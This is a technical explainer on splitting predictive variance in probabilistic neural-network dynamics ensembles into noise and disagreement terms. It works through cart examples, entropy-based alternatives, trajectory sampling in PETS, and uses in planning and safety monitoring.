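# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in probabilistic dynamics ensembles

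## What does a probabilistic dynamics ensemble predict, and why split its uncertainty?

A probabilistic dynamics ensemble is a set of neural networks that are all trained to predict how the same system changes over time. Each network takes in the system's current state and a control input, and returns a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian, over the state one step later. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning use these ensembles to plan in systems that behave partly at random. A prediction can be uncertain because the system is random or because the networks were trained on too little data from it. Practitioners usually estimate the randomness from the variances that the networks predict, and the lack of knowledge from how much their predicted means differ.

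### Learning the transition distribution

The *state* $s$ of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one time step, such as positions and velocities. The *action* $a$ is whatever the controller does at that step, such as applying a motor torque. The *transition distribution* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of each possible next state $s'$ given the current state and action.

Take a cart on a straight track. Its state is its position, the action is the step that a controller commands, and the cart lands at

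$$s' = s + a + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.04).$$

The true noise variance is 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2), so about 95% of landings fall within 0.4 of the intended spot. The cart's operator doesn't know this variance and has to estimate it from recorded landings.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that scores each step. Model-based reinforcement learning first fits a model of the transition distribution to recorded triples of state, action and next state, then uses the model to work out how to act. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) did this by planning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their controller generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and scores the predicted reward. It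 executes only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the resulting state.

A controller can practise inside a learned model without using the real robot. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-wheeled robot, the Mini Wheelbot, whose learned controller substantially outperformed a conventional predictive controller after only 11 minutes of real driving. The paper also describes the standard failure, model exploitation, in which the controller settles on behaviour that earns high reward in the model only because the model is wrong there. Since a planner searches for the most promising prediction, it tends to find errors that make the predicted reward too high.

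### What one member outputs

Each network in the ensemble is called a *member*. Given a state and an action, a member outputs a mean $\mu$ for the next state and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each coordinate. The covariance matrix is diagonal, so the member models the random errors in different coordinates as independent.

The training loss is the Gaussian *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which is low when a member gave high probability to the next state that actually occurred. For one coordinate, leaving out constants, it is

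$$\frac{(s' - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2 .$$

The difference $s' - \mu$ is the *residual*. A very small variance makes the first term very large unless the residual is also tiny, and a very large variance makes the second term grow, so minimizing the loss moves the variance towards a value in between. The data contain no label for the variance. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the observed outcome supervises the mean directly, while the variance is trained only through the size of the errors.

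In the cart example, suppose a member predicts the mean exactly. Its average loss is then $0.04/\sigma^2 + \ln \sigma^2$, which is about −2.22 at the true variance of 0.04. An overconfident variance of 0.01, a quarter of the true value, raises the loss to −0.61, and an underconfident variance of 0.16, four times the true value, raises it to −1.58. In general, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared residual, whatever caused the residuals.

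All this holds only where there are data. The loss does not constrain the variance at inputs far from the training set, where Chua and colleagues saw it occasionally collapse to zero or grow towards infinity. They therefore kept the output between the lowest and highest variances found on the training data. This prevents extreme values, but a variance within the bounds can still be arbitrary.

### Why train several members, and on which data?

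A single network predicts one mean at an unfamiliar input, with no sign that it is a guess. In an ensemble of five networks, the five means are close together near the training data because every network has to fit the same observations. Far from the data, no observations constrain the means, so they can differ. A large spread among them is therefore a warning that the ensemble is extrapolating.

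For this to work, the members must differ. Different random initial weights and a different order of training examples are enough to lead networks to different solutions. The *bootstrap* adds another difference by giving each member its own sample of $N$ transitions, drawn with replacement from the $N$ recorded ones. The chance that a given transition appears at least once in a sample is $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1-1/e$, or about 63%, as $N$ grows. With 1,000 recorded landings of the cart, each member would train on about 632 distinct ones.

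The bootstrap may not be worth the lost data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out the general method of using several networks that each predict a mean and variance. They trained every network on the full dataset and found that bootstrapping made results worse. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon et al. (2020) adjusted for the roughly 37% of the data missing from each bootstrap sample and still found no benefit over simpler baselines.

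Dynamics modellers have mostly kept the bootstrap anyway. Chua and colleagues used it, and so do *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) and *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026). One argument for it is that resampling approximates how the model's predictions would change had we collected different data, whereas new initial weights only vary the training run. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separated the two contributions and found that randomness in training made up the larger share, though they tested classification, not dynamics.

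### Noise and ignorance

A wheeled robot drives around a large hall. Beside an open loading door, gusts of wind push it sideways, a little differently on each pass. It has never driven in the far corner, where the floor might be dry concrete or wet tile. The robot's next position is hard to predict in both places. A thousand passes by the door would show how strong the gusts tend to be, but the next gust would still be hard to predict. A few passes through the corner would probably be enough to learn what the floor is like.

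The gusts are an example of *aleatoric uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the next state that remains even if the true transition distribution is known. The corner is an example of *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what that distribution is. If the corner also has gusts, it has both kinds.

The division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends partly on the modeller. If the modeller fits the robot with a wind gauge and adds the reading to its state, some of what counted as noise becomes predictable. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the decomposition a modelling convention because the same variability can get either label, depending on the model class and the input features. Once the modeller has fixed the state and the action, though, the cart's 0.04 is a fact about the cart, and an estimate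 of it can be right or wrong.

The ensemble supplies two such estimates. The *noise term* is the average of the members' predicted variances, and the *disagreement term* is the variance of their predicted means. Their sum is the *total variance*. The two terms may be inaccurate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, though many papers call them by those names. *Biased Dreams* (2026) states one condition: agreement between members indicates a reliable model only if the members have enough capacity to represent the dynamics. For example, five networks that are all too simple to represent a bump in the floor may closely agree on predictions that fit a smooth floor. Their residuals at the bump will then be large, and because the loss matches the predicted variance to the squared residuals, the error will be counted in the noise term. *Misattribution* means counting ignorance in the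 noise term or noise in the disagreement term.

### PETS and its ablation

The standard design for dynamics models is PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"), from Chua and colleagues. It uses five bootstrapped members, each with a Gaussian output, and rolls predictions forward by random sampling. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS matched the final performance of leading methods that learn without a model, including soft actor-critic, with 8 times fewer samples, and proximal policy optimisation, with 125 times fewer.

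To find out which parts of the model mattered, they removed the predicted variance, the multiple members, or both, and measured the reward on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching with a robot arm, pushing with a robot arm, and making the half-cheetah run.

| Model type | Predicts a variance | Several members | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic ensemble | yes | yes | 1 |
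| Single probabilistic network | yes | no | 2 |
| Deterministic ensemble | no | yes | 3 |
| Single deterministic network | no | no | 4 |

The probabilistic ensemble came first on every task except the cart and pole, and the two middle-ranked types were close behind it. In a separate test that added Gaussian noise of up to 20% of the permitted range to the actions, probabilistic ensembles also performed better and more consistently than deterministic networks.

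Later comparisons found smaller gains, or none. *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning* (Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas, 2021) compared models using the same planner. Deterministic models did as well as probabilistic ones except where the task required multimodal predictions (several separate clusters of likely outcomes). Learning an input-dependent variance during training did improve predictions at longer horizons, perhaps because it regularises the fit. *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* (2021) reports no significant change on hard locomotion tasks when a PETS-style ensemble replaced a deterministic model. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) attributes the ensemble's success mainly to its smoothing of the controller's estimate of future reward, and reports that a single model with that smoothing built in outperformed the ensembles.

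So the 2018 ranking is mainly of historical interest, but the design is still in use. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) uses PETS with five networks as a baseline. However, these experiments mostly measure a controller's reward, which is weak evidence about the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, because a planner can do well when the total variance is roughly right but badly divided between the two.

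### Why the division matters for safety

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty may be only a refinement when a planner is maximizing reward, but it matters more when someone wants to use the model to support a safety claim, such as "this controller stays on the track with 99% probability". *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that such guarantees hold with respect to the model, and that a discrepancy between model and reality can weaken or void them.

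*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety filter entirely on predictions from a probabilistic ensemble. The filter replaces dangerous actions with the nearest safe ones, and it learns to avoid both failures and regions of high epistemic uncertainty. On two simulated tasks, it reduced failures during training by two orders of magnitude compared with established methods. They note that this safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the region it treats as certain. If the ensemble members all make the same mistake, their agreement is read as low epistemic uncertainty, and the filter will allow actions that lead into regions it should avoid.

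The two kinds of uncertainty also need different responses. After 100 landings from the same position with the same command, the cart's average landing point is known to within a standard error of 0.02. After 10,000 landings, the standard error falls to 0.002, but individual landings still vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not the noise, so the sensible response to noise is a wider safety margin. An exploring robot that confuses the two may keep returning to the windy door to try to predict noise that can't be predicted. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point for systems whose noise varies from state to state, where a noisy region can look like an unknown one even if the model has learned the dynamics correctly.

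A well-fitted model can become inaccurate when the robot or its environment changes, such as when a wheel wears down or a drone trained in simulation enters a warehouse whose layout has changed. A *mismatch* is a difference between the real transition distribution and the one the model learned. A *mismatch alarm* is a rule that signals a suspected mismatch when some monitored quantity passes a threshold. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how uncorrected prediction errors can leave a safety filter too cautious or, worse, overconfident in unsafe regions.

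To limit alarms caused by ordinary randomness, Kurečka and colleagues require the probability of ever raising a false alarm, over a run of any length, to stay below a chosen level. They also note that any single model learned from finite data is almost certainly a little wrong, so testing it for exact correctness would be uninformative. Their monitor instead tests whether the real system lies outside a set of plausible models. In their example, an agent on a line moves as intended with probability 0.75, and the model allows anything from 0.65 to 0.85. Then a wind shifts 0.2 of the probability to the right, so rightward moves succeed with probability 0.95 and leftward moves with probability 0.55, both outside the allowed range. If the agent moved left and right equally often, a monitor that only counted successes would miss the change, because 75% of moves would still succeed overall.

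Their models have finitely many states and explicit probability ranges, which a neural ensemble does not provide. With an ensemble, the alarm has to rely on the noise term for how much scatter is normal, and on the disagreement term for how far off the predicted mean might be before any change. The alarm can miss a real change if the noise term is too large, or mistake ordinary scatter for a change if it is too small.

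On the cart, a landing 0.5 from the predicted spot is no cause for alarm by itself, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 produces a miss at least that large about once in 80 steps. But if a worn wheel makes the cart land 0.2 short every time, the model no longer matches the cart, even though each shortfall is well within the normal range. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is built to distinguish these cases. It multiplies evidence across steps, so small persistent departures compound while isolated fluctuations have little lasting effect.

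## How is the variance split into two parts?

An ensemble of $M$ members gives $M$ distributions for the same next state, but most uses of the model need a single one. The usual way to combine them is a mixture in which each member's Gaussian has weight $1/M$. Sampling from it means picking a member at random and drawing the next state from its Gaussian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combine their networks this way, then replace the mixture with one Gaussian of the same mean and variance, because its quantiles are easier to compute. The noise term and the disagreement term come from the formula for the mixture's variance.

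### Deriving the two terms

Let member $m$ predict the mean $\mu_m$ and the variance $\sigma_m^2$. The mean of the mixture is the average of the members' means:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m .$$

A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the next step is the average of $s'^2$. For a single member this is $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$, and for the mixture it is the average of that over the members:

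$$\mathbb{E}[s'^2] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\right).$$

Subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(s') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m^2-\bar\mu^2\right).$$

The bracket is the variance of the means, because $\sum(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$ expands to $\sum\mu_m^2 - M\bar\mu^2$. Therefore

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(s')}_{\text{total variance}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{noise term}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement term}} .$$

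This is the *law of total variance*. The derivation doesn't rely on the members' predictions being Gaussian, so the law holds exactly for any members with a finite mean and variance. It also holds however inaccurate the members are, so even the two terms from five untrained networks would add up to the total variance.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) used the law of total variance to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights. This decomposition is the most common one in regression according to *Position* (2025), and *probly* (2026) still lists it as standard.

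### A worked example with five members

Suppose the controller commands a step that should take the cart to position 1.0, and five members make these predictions:

| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Predicted variance | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Squared distance from the average mean | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

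The noise term is 0.04, which happens to match the cart's true noise variance. The disagreement term is 0.02, so the total variance is 0.06 and disagreement makes up a third of it. Standard deviations do not add in this way. They are 0.20 for noise and 0.14 for disagreement, which sum to 0.34, but the total standard deviation is 0.245.

Some software divides the squared distances by $M-1$ instead of $M$. Here that divides 0.10 by four, which raises the disagreement term to 0.025. Both versions are legitimate. Dividing by five gives the exact variance of this mixture, while dividing by four gives an unbiased estimate of how much the mean would vary across all the networks that the same training procedure could have produced. The default variance function divides by $M$ in NumPy and by $M-1$ in PyTorch, so a threshold tuned in one library can be off by 25% in the other.

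That 25% is small next to the sampling error. If the five means are independent draws from a Gaussian, a 95% confidence interval for the variance of that Gaussian runs from about 0.009 to 0.21. Five members are enough to distinguish tiny disagreement from large disagreement, but too few to estimate it precisely at a single input.

### Several state dimensions

With several state coordinates, $\mu_m$ becomes a vector and the variance becomes a covariance matrix $\Sigma_m$. The same steps give

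$$\mathrm{Cov}(s') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Sigma_m + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^{\top}.$$

*Uncertainty Quantification in Probabilistic Machine Learning Models* (Ajirak, Ravishankar and Djurić, 2025) states this law of total covariance for probabilistic models in general, averaging over all plausible parameter values instead of over $M$ members.

For example, add velocity to the cart's state. Let the members' velocity means be 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and let every member predict a velocity variance of 0.01. Then

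$$\mathrm{Cov}(s') = \begin{pmatrix}0.04 & 0\\ 0 & 0.01\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.02 & 0.02\\ 0.02 & 0.02\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.06 & 0.02\\ 0.02 & 0.03\end{pmatrix}.$$

The members that predict a far landing also predict a high velocity, so their errors in the two coordinates are correlated, which gives the off-diagonal entry of 0.02. The noise matrix is diagonal by design, so these members could not represent a gust that increases position and velocity together.

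An alarm or a planner often needs one number per prediction. A common choice is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which here is 0.05 for noise and 0.04 for disagreement. But the trace depends on units, so recording position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the position variances by 10,000 and makes them dominate the sum. Dividing each coordinate by its spread in the training data before taking the trace avoids this.

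### The entropy version

Depeweg and colleagues also gave a second decomposition, which measures uncertainty by *differential entropy*:

$$H(p) = -\int p(s')\ln p(s')\,ds' .$$

Entropy is low when a distribution concentrates its probability in a small region. For a Gaussian it equals $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, in units called nats. The decomposition is

$$\underbrace{H(s')}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(s'\mid m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(s';m)}_{\text{mutual information}} .$$

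The expected entropy corresponds to the noise term and the mutual information to the disagreement term. The mutual information measures how much we would learn about which member is right by observing the next state. It is zero only if all the members predict the same distribution.

In the five-member example, the expected entropy is −0.197, the total entropy is 0.012 (by numerical integration) and the mutual information is 0.209. Entropy can be negative because a narrow density can exceed 1, which makes its logarithm positive. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) lists entropy's lack of a lower bound as a drawback in regression, along with its dependence on the choice of variables. Switching from metres to centimetres would raise both entropies by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, but leave the mutual information at 0.209 because the shift cancels in the subtraction.

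*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that the two decompositions are cases of one generalised law of total variance. They can still rank inputs differently, for two reasons.

Mutual information depends on how large the disagreement is relative to the noise. If all members predict the same variance, it is at most

$$\tfrac12\ln\left(1+\frac{\text{disagreement term}}{\text{noise term}}\right),$$

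because no distribution with a given variance has higher entropy than a Gaussian. With a disagreement term of 0.02 and a noise term of 0.04, the limit is 0.20. In a windy spot with a noise term of 0.4, the same disagreement gives at most 0.024. The members know the cart's average landing point equally badly in both places, but a single landing in the wind reveals much less about it.

Mutual information also can't exceed $\ln M$, because an observation can at most identify which of the $M$ members is right. For five members, the limit is 1.61. If their means were 100 times further apart, the disagreement term would rise from 0.02 to 200, but the mutual information would level off at 1.61. A monitor that uses mutual information therefore can't distinguish a bad extrapolation from a much worse one.

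Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy version on problems where they knew the true noise. In one, they drew 750 points from a curve with varying noise, with few points in two stretches. The mutual information was highest where data were scarce, but the total entropy did not identify those stretches. They also simulated a river where a canoe returns to the start if it drifts past one end. The mutual information peaked near that end, although data were scarcest elsewhere, because the sudden return makes the dynamics harder to learn.

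### Approximating the mixture's entropy

The total entropy of the example needed numerical integration because the entropy of a Gaussian mixture has no known closed form. For one Gaussian, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves a quadratic, whose average is easy to compute. For a mixture, the formula contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which doesn't simplify.

*Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances* (Kolchinsky and Tracey, 2017) reviews the alternatives. Numerical integration works only in low dimensions. Random sampling is unbiased and can be as accurate as desired, but it is slow because it evaluates every member's density at each sampled state.

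Another approach uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p\ln(p/q)$, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero only if they are identical. The mutual information equals the average KL divergence from each member to the mixture. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of these divergences, which for five members is five times the mutual information. This sum is no easier to compute directly, because the mixture is still inside the logarithm.

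Comparing the members with each other removes the mixture. For two Gaussians,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)=\frac12\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_i^2}+\frac{\sigma_i^2+(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}-1\right],$$

which takes only a few operations. Kolchinsky and Tracey combine such pairwise distances $D$ into an estimate of the mixture's entropy. The matching estimate of the mutual information is

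$$\hat I = -\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-D(p_i\|p_j)}\right).$$

They prove that using the KL divergence for $D$ gives an upper bound, and that using the Bhattacharyya distance, which is based on how much two distributions overlap, gives a lower bound. The bounds meet when the members fall into tight, widely separated groups. The five members in the example partially overlap, so the bounds are loose, at 0.12 and 0.39 for a true value of 0.21.

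In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators*, Berry and Meger (2023) used pairwise-distance estimators to choose training data for dynamics models of simulated robots. They report that the estimators ran up to 100 times faster than sampling. On a humanoid with 257 output dimensions, the final prediction error was 3.4 with the KL version and 10.7 with sampling. Part of that gap arose because sampling was slow and chose among only 100 candidate inputs per round, while the pairwise method chose among 10,000. On the smaller Hopper robot, sampling did as well as the pairwise method once it had enough samples. Berry and Meger acknowledge that their estimators are biased. The bias would matter for an alarm with a fixed threshold, but they argue that it doesn't matter when the goal is only to rank inputs.

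Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, score every transition that a PETS-style ensemble simulates. For each pair of members, they construct an intermediate Gaussian and average the KL divergences from the two members to that Gaussian. They then average the results over all pairs. This *geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* has a closed form, but it is a separate measure and not an estimate of the mutual information.

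### Members that agree on the mean but not on the variance

Now suppose all five members predict a mean of 1.0, four with a variance of 0.01 and the fifth with a variance of 0.16. The average variance is again 0.04.

| Measure | Means differ (first example) | Only variances differ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise term | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Disagreement term | 0.02 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Average pairwise geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.161 | 0.552 |

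The second ensemble has no epistemic uncertainty when measured by the disagreement term, about as much as the first when measured by mutual information, and more than three times as much as the first when measured by the pairwise score.

Epistemic uncertainty includes uncertainty about the variance of the transition distribution as well as its mean, so zero is the wrong answer here. A landing 0.5 from the predicted spot is five standard deviations out for four of the members and only 1.25 for the fifth. Whether that landing is surprising depends on which of them is right, and the disagreement term does not capture this uncertainty. A modeller can detect it by also checking the spread of the predicted variances.

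Gaussian members can differ only in mean and variance, but more flexible members can match on both and still disagree. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) compares a distribution spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 with one concentrated in two small patches on opposite sides. Both have the same mean and a variance of 1, though the second rules out most of the circle.

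Mutual information is not necessarily the better measure. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) finds that the entropy-based measures behave questionably in several settings, and questions whether total uncertainty should be split into a sum at all. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* that most formal comparisons concern classification. The variance terms are practical for monitoring because they have the same units as a squared residual, so an alarm can compare the two directly.

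### When do the two terms equal the two kinds of uncertainty?

The law of total variance guarantees only that the terms add up. Reading them as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty requires three further conditions:

1. The members behave like independent draws from the correct *posterior*, the probability distribution over network weights given the training data.
2. The model class contains the truth, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the real transition distribution.
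3. The inputs hold all the state that affects what happens next.

The cart example illustrates the posterior condition. Suppose the noise variance is known to be 0.04, and an operator has recorded $n$ landings after the same command. With a flat prior, the posterior for the average landing point is Gaussian with variance $0.04/n$, so members drawn from it would have a disagreement term of about $0.04/n$. The example's value of 0.02 is therefore right after two landings. After 100 landings, the right value is 0.0004, and the same five members would overstate the epistemic variance by a factor of 50. The disagreement among neural networks trained from different initial weights need not match $0.04/n$.

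Methods designed to approximate the posterior can still do so poorly. Depeweg and colleagues tried several on the same network, and only one setting of their own method gave a split similar to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they treat as the gold standard.

Even with perfect posterior draws, the noise term is only an average of the noise variances that are plausible given the data, though it approaches the true variance as data accumulate. For the entropy version, Guilhoto and colleagues prove that the mutual information goes to zero and the expected entropy goes to the entropy of the true distribution if the model class contains that distribution and training converges to the right weights.

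For a Gaussian ensemble, containing the truth means that the networks can represent both the average next state and the noise around it, and that the noise is Gaussian. *Position* distinguishes five sources of epistemic uncertainty: approximation error, estimation bias, data uncertainty, procedural uncertainty and distributional uncertainty. Retraining on different data or from different initial weights makes members vary, so their disagreement can reflect data and procedural uncertainty. It can miss approximation error, which is the error that remains even in the best available model. The result can be a *shared bias*, where all members make the same error in the predicted mean, as with the bump in the floor.

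What counts as noise depends on which inputs the model has. Suppose a worn wheel makes the cart land 0.2 short in half of the recorded runs, and the state doesn't include wheel wear. Given the inputs, the average landing is 0.1 short and the variance is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, by the law of total variance. Even a perfect ensemble would converge to a noise term of 0.05, with no disagreement among its members. Depeweg and colleagues follow this convention. They give their model an extra random input for unobserved features and count its effect as aleatoric. Adding a wear sensor's reading to the state would remove the extra 0.01, much as the wind gauge made some of the gusts predictable.

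## How do planners use the two parts, and does separating them help?

The law of total variance splits the uncertainty of a single prediction, but a planner simulates many steps in a row. How the members' errors build up over those steps depends on how the planner combines the members.

### Trajectory sampling

PETS simulates by *trajectory sampling*. The planner starts several imaginary copies of the system, called *particles*, at the current state. It assigns each particle to an ensemble member and, at each step, draws the particle's next state from the Gaussian that member predicts. Chua and colleagues used 20 particles and five members. They described two versions of the method. In TS∞ ("TS-infinity"), a particle keeps the same member for the whole simulation, while in TS1 it gets a newly drawn member at every step.

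The argument for TS∞ is that each particle should follow one ensemble member throughout, because the real dynamics stay the same from step to step and each member is one guess at them. This also keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separable at every step. The variance among particles that share a member, averaged over the members, estimates the aleatoric part. The variance of the members' average particle positions estimates the epistemic part.

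Suppose the five members in the cart example predict landings that differ from the command by 0, +0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.2, wherever the cart is. Suppose also that all five predict a noise variance of 0.04. The disagreement term for one step is 0.02, as before. Under TS∞, a particle repeats the same offset at each step, so after two steps the offsets have doubled and their variance has quadrupled to 0.08. The noise variance has doubled, also to 0.08.

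Under TS1, the two offsets are independent draws, so they contribute only 0.04 to the variance. If the planner groups the particles by their latest member, the variance is 0.02 between groups and 0.10 within them. The within-group variance, which serves as the estimate of noise, therefore includes the members' disagreement at the first step.

| Variance of the cart's position | TS∞, 2 steps | TS1, 2 steps | TS∞, 10 steps | TS1, 10 steps |
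|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within members | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Between members | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.16 | 0.12 | 2.40 | 0.60 |

After ten steps, the real cart's noise has a variance of 0.40. TS1 gives a total variance of 0.60, which is too high as an estimate of that noise. It is also far too low as an estimate of the uncertainty about where the cart will end up, given that one of the five members is right, because TS1 lets errors cancel that would persist. The two versions' totals differ this much only because each member's offset is the same everywhere. If a member's errors at successive positions were unrelated, both versions would give the same total, though TS1 would still mix the epistemic and aleatoric parts.

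TS∞ also has a practical weakness. Splitting twenty particles among five members leaves four for each, so each member's average is noisy. After two steps, the variance between these averages would be about 0.016 even if all five members predicted the same distribution.

TS1 has nevertheless become the usual choice, as Frauenknecht and colleagues note in their 2026 overview.

### Planning without the split

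PETS scores a plan by the average reward over all its particles, so it never uses the two parts separately. Chua and colleagues left doing so for future work. They compared trajectory sampling with simpler simulation methods, such as following only the mean prediction or replacing the particles with a single Gaussian at each step. The choice of model mattered more than the simulation method, and the more elaborate methods brought only minor gains. The single Gaussian was competitive on low-dimensional tasks but unreliable on the half-cheetah. In their cart-pole test with noisy actions, a probabilistic ensemble generally performed consistently only with a method that carried its uncertainty forward.

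A planner can compute the average reward one step ahead without separating the two parts, because that average depends only on the mixture. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) merges the ensemble into one Gaussian with the total covariance, which combines both parts. It then uses a value function (an estimate of future reward) whose average under a Gaussian has an exact formula. This planner stayed stable as observation noise increased, while planners that sampled next states or used only the mean got worse.

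Offline reinforcement learning gave researchers a reason to go beyond averages. The controller learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect new data to correct the model, so it needs another protection against model exploitation. MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts from the simulated reward a penalty proportional to the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. It therefore uses an output meant to represent noise to keep the controller away from places where the model lacks data. On the cart, five members that all predicted a variance of 0.04 would produce a penalty proportional to 0.2, whether their means agreed or were metres apart.

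In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) showed that predicted variance can still reveal errors caused by a model being too simple, which methods based on uncertainty about the network's weights can miss. They concluded that using both signals looked more promising than using either alone. However, a penalty on predicted variance also discourages the controller from entering places where the dynamics are noisy but well understood.

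In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with several alternatives, including the largest distance between two members' means and the standard deviation of the whole mixture. They also studied how the penalties interact with other settings, such as the number of members and the length of the simulations. An automatic search found settings that were very different from the existing hand-tuned ones and performed much better. A ranking of penalties under one group's hand-tuned settings is therefore weak evidence about which part of the variance a planner should penalise.

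### A penalty on noise and a bonus for disagreement

In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) present RAZER, a planner that avoids noise because noise makes the system hard to control. It also seeks out places where the ensemble members disagree, because data from there will improve the model. It measures both noise and disagreement with a procedure called PETSUS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling and uncertainty separation").

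PETSUS moves its particles as TS1 does, so it can't separate the parts by grouping particles. Instead it measures noise as the average variance that the members predict for the particles at each step. To measure disagreement, it also simulates a path without random draws, where each state is simply the predicted mean. At each step along this path it computes

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m[\mu_m]}_{\text{spread of means}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m[\sigma_m^2]}_{\text{spread of variances}} .$$

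The second term detects when members predict the same mean but different noise, which the disagreement term misses. For the earlier ensemble with four predicted variances of 0.01 and one of 0.16, this term is 0.0036. But the two terms have different units. With position in metres, 0.0036 is small compared with a typical spread of means, such as 0.02. In centimetres, they become 360,000 and 200, so the second term dominates.

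The description is also unclear about whether the members share one mean path or each follow their own. For the cart, the spread of means at the second step would be 0.02 on a shared path and 0.08 on separate paths, because the offsets accumulate only when the paths are separate.

RAZER adds three terms to the cost of a plan:

- a penalty proportional to the square root of the noise measure, summed over the steps
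- a bonus proportional to the square root of the disagreement measure, also summed over the steps
- a large penalty for each step at which the probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a chosen limit

Vlastelica and colleagues tested the RAZER planner on four simulated tasks. In BridgeMaze, a cube has to cross one of three bridges over lava. The shortest bridge has random crosswinds, another is longer but calm, and the longest has protective walls. During training, PETS found one workable route and stopped exploring, while larger bonuses led RAZER to visit more of the maze. When both planners were then given the same well-trained model, PETS reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs and RAZER in up to 96%. But when the noise penalty was too large, RAZER planned so cautiously that the cube barely moved.

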